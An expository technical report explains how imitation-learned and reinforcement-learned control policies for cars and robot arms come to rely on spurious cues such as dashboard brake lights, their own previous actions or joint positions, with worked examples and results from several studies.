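# Why more data, longer observation histories or higher training return can entrench spurious cues in learned policies

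## What a spurious cue is, and why a policy's training score can hide it

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For a self-driving car or a robot arm, the rule is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs a steering angle or motor commands. Training finds the rule from recordings of an expert or from rewards, and it can find one that works for the wrong reason. This happens when something in the observation correlates with the right action but isn't the reason for it. Researchers call the resulting failure causal confusion, and some have argued that it can get worse as a policy receives more to learn from.

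Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to learn from recordings. A person drives the car, or moves the arm by remote control, and the recording yields $N$ pairs, each an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took. Training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make its average prediction error small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi(o_i),a_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the gap between the policy's action and the expert's. The formula does not include why the expert acted, and *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using people's eye movements to train policies, identifies this omission as the root of the problem.

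Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The agent acts, and after each step it receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Training adjusts the policy to make the average return as high as possible.

Under either method, the policy may receive only the current observation or an observation history, which also includes past observations. The number of observations is the context length. Some tasks are impossible without a history. For example, a robot searching a room for an object has to remember where it has already looked (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *BPP*).

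### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of causal confusion. Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive by behavioral cloning. Network A receives images that show the windshield and the dashboard, while network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but on the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the light is on. Because the light was masked out of B's images, B learned to attend to a pedestrian in the road instead.

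The pedestrian is a cause, a feature of the situation that the right action depends on. The light is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right action in training but does not determine it. De Haan and colleagues call such features nuisance variables or nuisance correlates. When a policy mistakes one for a cause, they call the failure "causal misidentification", another name for causal confusion. The light correlates with braking because a driver who braked a moment ago turned it on and is probably still braking.

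The two cars are a thought experiment, but the same paper also reports real experiments on video games and simulated control tasks. Other researchers have since built something similar to the dashboard. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) drew icons along the top of images from the CARLA driving simulator, using a red circle for the brake light and arrows for the steering and throttle. The icons changed neither the simulated physics nor the expert's actions, but driving scores fell, even for networks given extra training to focus on the relevant objects. On the training routes, those networks averaged 62.36 without the icons and 44.73 with them. On new routes, their average fell from 30.17 to 26.76, a drop smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

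How would one tell which feature a policy acts on? Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a definition that doubles as a test. Write $S$ for the causes in a scene and $T$ for everything else in it. A policy is robust to the other features if

$$P(\pi(o)\mid do(S=s,\,T=t))=P(\pi(o)\mid do(S=s,\,T=t'))$$

for every choice of $s$, $t$ and $t'$. The symbol $do$ means that someone sets the features deliberately, as opposed to waiting for them to occur. In the car, one would keep the road ahead empty and switch the dashboard light on and off. If the policy's braking follows the switch, it relies on the light. Passing the test does not make a policy good, since a policy that always takes the same action passes too.

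### When a cue does no harm

A policy can rely on a spurious cue for a long time without anybody noticing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* makes the general point that if situations in deployment follow the same distribution as those in training, the cue still accompanies the right action, so a policy that follows it still acts correctly.

*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on visual imitation learning, gives the example of a robot that must grasp a cup standing next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 10 centimetres to the right of the cup. Then "reach for the cup" and "reach 10 centimetres to the left of the bowl" pick out the same spot in every demonstration. So does "reach 5 centimetres to the left of the midpoint between them", or any other weighted mixture of the two rules. Infinitely many policies therefore fit the data equally well and have the same training error. *CIVIL* derives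 this for linear policies, where correlated inputs make it possible to change the weights in some directions without changing any output on the training data. All these policies grasp the cup as long as the bowl stays in the same place relative to it, but if the bowl moves relative to the cup, only the policy that relies on the cup alone still succeeds.

Moving the bowl is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives an example with a real robot and a bookshelf. The robot had to pull out a target book, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations showed both motions equally often, but each motion appeared more often with one background colour, and the horizontal pull's colour was white. When tested against a white background,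 the policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally when a book lay on top, and that book fell. The researchers traced the failures to the demonstrations that paired white with the horizontal pull. After they rebalanced the data to correct for this, success rose to 84%.

A demonstration with a white background and a stacked book can be called a distinguishing case, meaning a training situation in which following the cue and following the cause lead to different actions. The colours usually, but not always, accompanied the motions, so the original data presumably contained a few such cases, though evidently not enough.

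In both examples, something outside the robot broke the match between cue and cause. A policy can also break it through its own actions, which makes the brake light more troublesome than the bowl. The lamp reflects the expert's decisions in the recordings, but the policy's own decisions once it takes over. Even if the road, camera and dashboard stay the same, the car never begins to brake, because the policy brakes only if the lamp is on and the lamp comes on only if the policy brakes.

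### Two scores for one policy

The usual check on a trained network is its held-out loss, the prediction error on expert data not used in training. This reveals when a network has only memorised its examples, but not the brake-light policy's reliance on a spurious cue.

Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, and in one minute of driving the expert stops once, for five seconds. That makes 600 images, 50 of them with the brake on. A policy that brakes exactly when the lamp is lit gets the first image of the stop wrong, because the lamp is still dark when the driver decides to brake. It also brakes for one image too long at the end, so it is right on 598 of the 600 images. A policy that responds to pedestrians, but starts braking half a second earlier than this driver did, gets five images wrong. The lamp works the same way in the held-out recordings, so the light-following policy scores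 better there too. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out loss would pick the light-following policy, even though it cannot stop the car.

Driving on the road tests a policy's closed-loop performance, which is how well it does when its own actions determine what it sees next. Held-out loss doesn't measure this, because every observation in the held-out set follows from the expert's actions.

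Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared policies' error on held-out demonstrations with their success on a small robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four policy designs on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, scored them on 25 held-out demonstrations, and ran 930 trials on the arm. The policies with the lowest held-out error were Diffusion Policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. They succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of their trials the arm never left its resting position.

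A held-out set of demonstrations cannot contain a failure to move, since the person demonstrating always moved. Holding still can even improve a policy's score on that set, because the recordings opened with a short idle stretch in which holding still is the correct prediction. Cowling likens the mechanism to one known from driving, where stationary cars in the data mostly stay stationary, so being stationary becomes a predictor of staying stationary. After Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

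The cue was probably not the only reason the arm failed to start. Cowling tested it in dimmer light than the demonstrations had, and in a brighter room the same untrimmed policies started in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 2 of 50 in the dim one. The study also covers only one task in one laboratory, and it scored the designs over different lengths of predicted motion, which partly explains the odd ranking. SmolVLA and π0.5, which both start from pretrained networks, do allow a like-for-like comparison. After 200 demonstrations they had almost the same held-out error (4.98 and 5.11), yet they succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials. Among trials in which the arm moved at all, they succeeded in 71% and 73%. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from failures to start, which held-out error could not detect. When the arm did start, SmolVLA's held-out error tracked its success closely, so the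 score is informative about situations that the demonstrations contain but not about those they leave out.

### The claim, and two rival explanations

An engineer whose policy performs badly normally gives it more data, a longer memory or more training. This report is about the claim that each of these can entrench a spurious cue, meaning that the policy's reliance on the cue persists or grows as its training score improves. The training score is prediction error for a cloned policy and return for a policy that learns from reward.

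"More data" can mean more information in each observation or more demonstrations, and the two are easily confused. De Haan and colleagues wrote that access to more *information* can make a policy worse, and their example adds a dashboard to each image while keeping the number of images the same. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues retell the example in their 2022 survey, *Causal Machine Learning*, as one in which more *data* does the harm. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, give a separate argument that more demonstrations can do harm. They observe that most real driving consists of a few simple behaviors plus rare reactions to rare events. As recordings are added, the common behaviors accumulate faster than the variety does, and performance can fall. Evidence for either claim does not establish the other.

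Longer observation histories introduce new cues, especially traces of the expert's previous actions, which a policy can learn to repeat.

In reinforcement learning, if the cue and the cause indicate the same action throughout training, a policy that follows the cue earns as much reward as one that follows the cause. A rising return therefore does not show that the policy has switched from the cue to the cause. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) studies this problem in policies that learn from a fixed log of past actions and rewards, without trying actions themselves.

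The claim that a policy's reliance on a spurious cue persists is much weaker than the claim that it grows, and evidence for one may not support the other. Showing either requires tracking both the training score and the policy's reliance on the cue, over the course of training or across datasets of different sizes. Reliance is measured by changing the cue while holding the causes fixed. Poor closed-loop performance is suggestive at best, because a policy can fail for reasons unrelated to the cue. In Cowling's laboratory, for example, dim light caused some of the poor performance.

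Two groups working on robot-arm policies with long observation histories explain the failures differently. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes them largely to too few demonstrations and an ill-suited network architecture, and finds that long histories themselves are much less fragile than earlier work had suggested. Mark and colleagues attribute the failures to poor coverage, where coverage means how much of the range of situations or histories met in use is represented in the training data. They argue that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so no practical set of demonstrations can keep up.

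## Why adding information to the input can produce a worse policy

A policy can always ignore an input, so it seems that an extra sensor can at worst do nothing. For predicting the expert's actions in the recordings, this is correct. Let $O$ be the inputs that a policy already has, $W$ an extra input and $A$ the expert's action. The best predictor that uses both $O$ and $W$ does at least as well as the best predictor that uses $O$ alone:

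$$\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(A-g(O,W))^2\big]\;\le\;\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(A-f(O))^2\big]$$

The difference between the two sides is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[A\mid O,W]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid O])^2\big],$$

the average squared amount by which knowing $W$ changes the best guess of the action. It is greater than zero whenever $W$ improves a guess that the other inputs leave uncertain. Nothing in the formula depends on whether $W$ is a cause. A brake light can lower the error just as a better camera can, because the averages run over the expert's recordings, where the light still accompanies braking.

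### A worked example

Suppose the right action is a number equal to a cause $C$, such as how hard the traffic ahead requires a car to brake. $C$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The learner doesn't observe $C$ directly. It observes a measurement of it, $X$, which equals $C$ plus noise of variance 0.25, and a cue, $W$, which equals $C$ plus independent noise of variance 0.05. The cue could be a dashboard gauge that shows how hard the driver is braking.

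The best linear predictor weights each reading in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its noise. The precisions are 4 for $X$ and 20 for $W$, and the variance of $C$ contributes 1, for a total of 25. The weights are $4/25=0.16$ on the view of the traffic and $20/25=0.80$ on the gauge, and the expected squared error is $1/25=0.04$. Without the gauge, the error is $1/5=0.20$, so adding the gauge removes four fifths of it. The improvement would also appear on held-out recordings.

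Now the policy takes over the driving. Suppose that $W$ becomes independent of $C$ but keeps its variance of 1.05. The error becomes

$$(1-0.16)^2\cdot 1+0.16^2\cdot 0.25+0.80^2\cdot 1.05\approx 1.38.$$

This is almost seven times the error of the policy without the gauge. It also exceeds the error of 1 that a policy would get by ignoring both readings and always outputting zero.

Full independence is a simplification, because a car that brakes late still brakes, so its gauge would stay somewhat related to the traffic. If $k$ is the covariance between $W$ and $C$ in use, which was 1 in the recordings, the error is about $1.384-1.344k$ and exceeds 0.20 once $k$ falls below 0.88. The correlation between cue and cause therefore only has to fall from 0.98 to 0.86 before the extra input makes the policy worse.

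The gauge gets so much weight because $X$ is a noisy observation of the traffic. If the noise in $X$ had a variance of 0.01, the weights would be about 0.83 on $X$ and 0.17 on the gauge, and if the learner saw $C$ exactly, the gauge would get no weight. Observing the cause more accurately reduces reliance on the cue, so the example does not show that policies should get less information in general.

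Here the data favor the cue, whereas in the case of the cup and the bowl in *CIVIL* they favored neither object.

### Showing a policy its previous action

De Haan and colleagues trace the link between cue and action to the previous time step, using a causal graph in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The observation at time $t$ is $X^t$, with components $X_1^t, X_2^t$ and so on, and the expert's action is $A^t$. Only some components have arrows to $A^t$, and these are its causes. The previous observation and action, grouped as $Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}]$, have arrows to the components of $X^t$. This makes $Z^t$ a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other.

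In the car example, $Z^t$ includes both the earlier braking that lit the lamp and the pedestrian's earlier position, which largely determines whether the driver is braking now. The lamp therefore correlates with current braking even though neither directly causes the other. That correlation can change once $Z^t$ includes the policy's own actions.

To test whether this matters in practice, de Haan and colleagues gave the policy its previous action as an extra input in five standard control tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and Pong, Enduro and UpNDown are Atari video games. The researchers used policies they had trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. For MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the list of numbers that describes the state. For the Atari games,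 they drew a symbol for it on the screen.

Each policy had a counterpart with the same architecture and demonstrations but without the previous action as input. In MountainCar and Hopper, the counterpart received random noise in its place. This control rules out the possibility that an extra number makes learning harder regardless of what it means.

The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations and measured reward over five runs. When the input excluded the previous action, reward rose toward the expert's as the dataset grew. Policies that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or did not reach it at any dataset size tested. Curves of this kind can't show what would happen with unlimited demonstrations.

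Held-out loss was close to zero for both kinds of policy, so it didn't reveal the problem. In Pong, the policy that saw its previous action had the lower held-out loss but earned less reward when it played.

These results fit the argument about residual information and extend it, showing that a cue can evidently do harm even when it barely improves prediction. In the worked example, the cue removed most of the error. In the benchmarks, the previous action could remove very little, because the original observations already allowed nearly perfect prediction, but policies that received it still did much worse.

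The harm also depended on the training method. De Haan and colleagues tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which lets the policy act in the environment and trains it until a second network cannot distinguish its behavior from the expert's. GAIL's reward did not differ significantly with and without the previous action as input. Its training includes the consequences of the policy's own actions, including cases in which repeating the last action is a mistake. However, GAIL needed about 1,500 practice runs on Hopper, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

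### Past positions in a driving simulator

The previous action was an artificial addition to these tasks, and de Haan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an input that an engineer might plausibly include. They found it in a table from an earlier paper, *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The game's own navigation system served as the expert and supplied 2.5 million images. Each network received the view through the windshield and an overhead drawing of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the drawing also showed where the car itself had recently been.

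The researchers tested the networks at eight locations that were not in the training data. They rotated the overhead drawing so that either the direction of travel or north was at the top. The table gives the average distance between times when the game had to take over. The held-out loss is the negative log likelihood of the expert's actions, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity.

| Top of the drawing | Past positions shown | Held-out loss | Distance between takeovers | Collisions per 100 m |
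|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

The networks predicted the expert's behavior better but drove worse when their input included past positions. The distance between takeovers fell by 46% in one orientation and 59% in the other. The collision figures are less certain because they varied widely between runs (one figure was 6.49, with a spread of 5.72).

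Wang and colleagues also added a road map to the drawing. That shortened the distance too, though by less, to 218.94 and 213.79. But the map slightly raised the held-out loss in both orientations, so an engineer who checked only that loss would have kept the past positions and left out the map.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor driving to behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data distribution. Memorising training examples does not explain the result, because it would have raised the held-out loss. De Haan and colleagues call the table strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but the table does not establish that the networks relied on the drawn positions as a cue, because nobody changed those positions while keeping the road the same. The networks may instead have driven poorly because small departures from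 the expert's driving left trails of positions unlike any in their training data.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which the car's own past status was enough to score well on benchmarks that compare predictions with recordings. The paper warns that a network given this input could therefore learn shortcuts that ignore the visual scene.

### Why recordings may not reveal the causes

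One way to stop a policy from treating a cue as a cause is to find out which inputs are causes and discard the rest. De Haan and colleagues prove that a policy cannot be right in every possible situation without this knowledge, but also show that a standard method for extracting it from recordings fails.

The proof uses the $do$ symbol again to distinguish setting a value from seeing it. A lit brake light in a recording is evidence that the driver is braking, but an engineer who switches on the bulb learns nothing about what the driver will do.

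Proposition 1 in de Haan and colleagues' paper compares the expert's causal model, with graph $G^*$, to a learner's model, with graph $\hat G$. Suppose the two give the same probabilities for the action however someone sets the inputs:

$$p_{G^*}(A\mid do(X))=p_{\hat G}(A\mid do(X))\quad\text{for all } X \text{ and } A.$$

If the models are also faithful, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, then $G^*=\hat G$. This is because setting the inputs removes the arrows from the past into $X$, so an input can be related to the action only if an arrow runs from it to the action. Two models that agree on the effect of every setting must therefore agree on which inputs have such an arrow.

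A model with an arrow from the lamp to the brake must therefore give wrong probabilities for some setting of the inputs. The car may never encounter that setting, so the proposition does not imply that the policy will fail on the road. The proposition also assumes that the inputs arrive as separate factors, such as "lamp" and "pedestrian", but a camera produces pixels.

A learner that has only recordings cannot set the value of any variable, so passive causal discovery methods try to recover the graph from patterns of independence in the data. For the graph above, an input is a cause if it still helps predict the expert's action once we know the previous observation and action, $Z^t$.

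De Haan and colleagues ran this test on MountainCar. They measured mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, first without and then with knowledge of $Z^t$:

| Input | Information about the action | Information once $Z^t$ is known |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

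The left column cannot identify the causes, because the previous action carries more information than one of them. In the right column, all three values are close to zero, so the test would classify none of the inputs as a cause. The largest value, 0.027 bits, is for the previous action. Since $Z^t$ already contains that action, the true value must be zero. The 0.027 bits can only be estimation error, and the values for both causes are smaller than that error.

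The test fails because MountainCar violates faithfulness. The car's next state follows from its previous state and action by fixed rules. $Z^t$ therefore determines the current state, so observing that state adds no information, even though the expert acts on it. De Haan and colleagues expect the same problem in many realistic tasks. For example, a robot's goal may stay the same throughout a run. The goal influences everything the robot does, but the previous observation already included it, so the test would not identify it as a cause. They conclude that a learner has to intervene, and in their method it does so by trying out candidate policies or querying the expert.

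Knowledge from outside the recordings can also help determine which inputs to use. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) assumes that the designer already has the causal graph, and applies a criterion that selects inputs which block every non-causal path between the action and the outcome. In one task, a simulated four-legged "ant" moves through a maze. The expert knows which way the ant's body faces, but the learner has only a compass. A hidden wind pushes the ant and also disturbs the compass, so the criterion excludes the compass.

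The experiment compared four imitation methods trained with the compass to counterparts trained without it. Three of the methods practise in the maze. When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, these three earned nearly the same return with the compass as without it, and sometimes more. After the wind changed, all four methods with the compass succeeded in 0% of runs in the medium-sized maze, while their counterparts succeeded in between 74.1% and 90.7%. Plain behavioral cloning without the compass succeeded in 77.9% of runs, compared with 87.6% for the expert.

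GAIL was among the methods that failed with the compass, although it had coped with the previous action in Hopper. Practice can reveal errors that arise from a policy's own actions, such as those caused by relying on the previous action, but it could not reveal the problem with the compass because the wind did not change during practice. A closed-loop test would have missed the problem for the same reason, unless the testers had varied the wind.

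The comparison is partly confounded because the policies without the compass also received a short window of past observations, which most of the methods needed to do well. The effect was also much smaller in another task, a medium-sized maze for a simulated humanoid, where cloning succeeded in 5.4% of runs with the misleading sensor and 10.4% without it.

### Cues that nobody planted

Tagor and colleagues built the misleading compass into their mazes, and de Haan and colleagues say they added the nuisance variables to their benchmarks to make evaluation easier. These experiments show that policies can learn to rely on misleading cues, but not how often ordinary inputs contain them.

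Robot arms are a better test, because engineers routinely give their policies an input that can mislead them. Along with camera images, many policies receive the arm's proprioceptive state, meaning its joint angles or gripper position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot to put a pen in a holder, starting from the pretrained robot policy π0 and recording every demonstration at a table 80 cm high. With the gripper's position as an input, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but in none of the 30 trials at 72 cm and none of the 30 at 90 cm.

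The researchers then altered the reported gripper position to compensate for the new table height, and the policy succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at both heights. The table, the pen and the camera images were unchanged, so this is close to the direct test of reliance, which is to change the cue while holding the causes fixed. In the demonstrations, the gripper's height had always indicated its distance from the pen, and the policy had learned to depend on that.

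Without the gripper's position as an input, the same policy still succeeded in all 30 trials with the table at 80 cm. At the two new heights it succeeded in 30 of 30 and 17 of 30 trials, and a pair of wide-angle wrist cameras raised the 17 to 29. Adding a camera could also make a policy worse. With the table at 100 cm, a policy with only the wide-angle wrist cameras succeeded in every trial, but one that also had an overhead camera failed in every trial.

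Removing the gripper's position from the input worked only when the cameras showed everything relevant and the policy output movements relative to the gripper's current position. With three other ways of representing actions, policies without the gripper's position still failed at the new heights. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a policy that depends on vision alone may be sensitive to changes in the background. Because they report success rates and not held-out loss, their trials show that policies relied on the cue, but not that it improved prediction.

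In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that adding the arm's state to the input can reduce success even without an outside change such as moving the table or the bowl. Across eight simulated tasks, policies with cameras alone succeeded in 72.6% of trials on average. Adding the arm's state in the most common way, by joining its features to the camera features, lowered the average to 62.8%. On six tasks with real robots, successes fell from 76 to 52 out of 120.

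To find out when the added input did harm, Lu and colleagues let a camera-only policy carry out an assembly task, then handed control for ten time steps to the policy that also received the arm's state. The switch made little difference during steady movements. It did noticeable harm when the arm had to change its motion and locate an object, which is when visual information matters most. Lu and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two inputs during training. The arm's state is a short list of numbers that the network can quickly use to reduce its prediction error, while the relevant differences between images can be only a few pixels. The network comes to depend on the numbers, and the part that processes images learns too little.

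If this explanation is right, the extra input need not do harm, and earlier findings were mixed. The paper on Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, reported that adding the arm's state generally made policies worse, while the paper on HPT, another such policy, reported clear improvements. Lu and colleagues therefore kept the input and changed the training. When the demonstrated motion was likely to be changing, they made smaller updates to the part of the network that processes the arm's state. Average success in simulation rose to 80.7%, well above that of the camera-only policies, and the real robots succeeded in 99 of 120 trials.

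Under the modified training, the loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower than under standard training, so the standard policies had not reached the lowest error they could. This differs from the gauge example, where the best possible predictor relies on the cue and better optimization only brings a policy closer to that predictor. These robots relied on the arm's state because it reduced the error quickly, and better training made them rely on it less.

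## Why a longer history invites the policy to copy itself

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input by hand. An observation history makes that unnecessary, because two successive camera images show how far the car moved, and from this a network can work out whether the driver was braking. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting failure the "copycat problem". The policy learns to predict the expert's previous action instead of the next one.

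Copying predicts well because expert actions change slowly. A driver who is braking in one image is almost always still braking in the next, so a network that recovers the last action and outputs it again makes few errors on both training and held-out recordings. On the road, however, the policy itself chose the last action. A policy that repeats it after stopping at a red light will stay stopped even after the light turns green, much as the brake-light policy never begins to brake.

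Wen and colleagues hypothesize that the problem arises under two conditions:

1. The expert's actions are strongly correlated over time.
2. The past actions are easy to recover from the observation history.

The first condition makes copying accurate and the second makes it possible. A policy that receives only the current image usually doesn't learn to copy, because a still image contains little information about motion.

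In the studies that Wen and colleagues reviewed, policies with observation histories predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies without them but earned less reward, so overfitting does not explain the problem.

### A copier and a reader

Suppose a driver has two actions, stop and go, and the road determines which is right. From one image to the next, the driver keeps the same action with probability 0.95. One policy, the copier, repeats the last action. Another, the reader, chooses its action from the current image alone. It is right 90% of the time, and its errors are random.

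In 1,000 held-out images, the driver changes action about 50 times. The copier gets those 50 images wrong and the rest right, so it scores 95%. The reader gets about 100 images wrong and scores 90%, but it gets about 45 of the 50 changes right, while the copier gets none.

Suppose each policy controls a car stopped at a light that has just turned green. The copier repeats its last action, which was to stop, so it never starts. The reader starts at the first image with probability 0.9, and the chance that it is still stopped after three images is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. It still drives badly, because it brakes by mistake on about one image in ten.

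A policy that sees both the last action and the road is most accurate on the recordings if it copies the last action. Suppose the last action was "stop" and the road now looks clear. Either the right action has changed and the reading is correct, which has probability $0.05\times0.90=0.045$, or nothing has changed and the reading is wrong, which has probability $0.95\times0.10=0.095$. Stopping is about twice as likely to match the driver, so the most accurate policy repeats the last action whatever the road looks like. Earlier images of the road don't help either, because the driver's last action in the recordings already shows what the road required at that moment. The view of the road affects the decision only if its error rate is below 5%, the rate at which the driver changes action.

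The example assumes that the policy always takes the more likely action. A policy that sampled actions according to their probabilities would go about a third of the time when the road looked clear, and would start after three or four images on average. The harm the cue does therefore depends partly on how a policy turns predictions into actions.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give the threshold in general form. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the fraction of "changepoints", the images at which past actions don't predict the expert's next one, and let $\theta^{R*}$ be the policy that would earn the most reward. If the copier's error is 1 at each changepoint and 0 elsewhere, training prefers the copier to the best driver whenever

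$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta^{R*})>\epsilon_{CP},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the recordings. In the example, 0.10 exceeds 0.05. The paper concedes that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some third policy might both predict better than the copier and earn more reward.

The inequality also shows one way more data can do harm. A camera that takes twice as many images per second doubles the dataset, but the driver changes action no more often. The fraction of changepoints halves while the road stays just as hard to read, so copying becomes more attractive.

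### Measuring copying in simulated robots

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in policies trained on six standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with robots such as Hopper, Walker2d (two-legged) and Reacher (an arm). They hid velocities and external forces from the cloned policies, so one observation no longer contained everything the robot needed. The experts, trained by reinforcement learning, had the full information. The cloned policies received either the current observation alone or the current and previous observations.

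The researchers then trained a separate small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the runs of the cloned policy with two observations. On all six tasks, the network predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. The second column below is the network's error on the expert divided by its error on the clone, and the others give average reward per episode.

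| Task | Error ratio | One observation | Two observations | Two, previous action hidden | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

Some failures visibly resembled copying. A Walker2d robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never moved from their resting position.

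Predictable actions are weaker evidence of copying than they appear, because a network that minimizes squared error tends to smooth out its expert's behavior even if it copies nothing. Wen and colleagues also report that more predictable policies earned a smaller share of the expert's reward, but Ant was an exception. Its clone was ten times as predictable as the expert and still earned about three quarters of the expert's reward. Policies don't always repeat themselves too much, and Torne and colleagues (2025) report some whose actions depend too little on earlier ones.

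The better evidence comes from hiding the previous action. Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into a set of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. They train a third network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the features, and they train the encoder to prevent this. Because the previous and next actions are so similar, removing all information about the previous action would also remove information about the next one. They therefore give the adversary the next action too, so that the encoder is trained to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action does not share. A further penalty limits the total information in the features.

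Reward rose on all six tasks, and more than tripled on Hopper. The conflict between reward and held-out loss is clearest in a version without the general penalty. On Hopper, its error on held-out demonstrations was more than ten times that of the ordinary clone (0.00948 against 0.00089), yet it earned a reward of 683 against the clone's 293. However, the general penalty also helped without the adversary, raising Walker2d's reward from 592 to 962 and HalfCheetah's to 1260, level with the full method. Hiding the previous action specifically therefore accounts for only part of the gains.

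These results show that the policies got less out of the longer history than they could have. The second observation still helped on five of the six tasks, and the small loss on Humanoid was well within the variation between runs, so the results don't show that a longer history makes a policy worse.

### The few images in which the action changes

A policy that copies past actions and one that responds to the road act differently only at the changepoints. In the 2021 paper, Wen and colleagues therefore left the demonstrations unchanged but gave the changepoints more weight in training. To find them, they first trained a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. Where it made large errors, the expert had presumably responded to something new, so they weighted those images more heavily when training the policy.

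The researchers tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator with dense traffic. Policies received either the current image or that image and six earlier ones, with or without the car's speed. The table gives the percentage of test drives the policies completed.

| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current image | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Current and earlier images | 33.0 | 25.7 |
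| Current and earlier images, changepoints weighted | 43.4 | 36.8 |

With the same recordings, the history hurt the policy that was given its speed and helped the one that was not. When the policy had its speed, the earlier images added little useful information but still revealed the last action. Without the speed, the policy needed those images, and they helped more than revealing the last action hurt. The harm is less certain than the benefit, because the figure of 42.7 varied by 8.7 points between runs.

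The errors on held-out recordings changed as the copycat account predicts. When the policy was given the speed, adding the history lowered its error on ordinary images but raised it at changepoints. Weighting the changepoints reversed both effects, and the overall held-out error rose slightly even though the car drove better.

With the speed withheld, the weighted policy had the lower error on both kinds of image. It even had a lower *unweighted* error on the training data than the policy trained to minimize that error. Ordinary training had evidently stopped at a copying solution although a more accurate one existed. Lu and colleagues found something similar in robot arms that relied on their own joint positions.

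Wen and colleagues saw cars fail to stay in their lane when training weighted the changepoints too heavily. They also warn that a mislabelled action looks like a changepoint and would get a high weight.

Training a network to predict changes in action is another way to make it more sensitive to them. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined the 100 hours of CARLA driving that both groups used. In 68.8% of steps, the squared difference between successive actions was below 0.001, with steering and acceleration each ranging from −1 to 1. The paper's policy has two pathways. The first receives the history and learns to predict the difference between the current action and the last, $a_t-a_{t-1}$, a task in which knowing the last action helps little. The second receives the current image and the first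 pathway's learned features, and outputs the action.

In dense traffic with the speed withheld, an ordinary policy with a history completed 34.1 of 100 drives on average, and the two-pathway policy completed 52.0. In regular traffic, the figures were 67.1 and 78.1, respectively. The ordinary policy often stopped for an obstacle and never started again.

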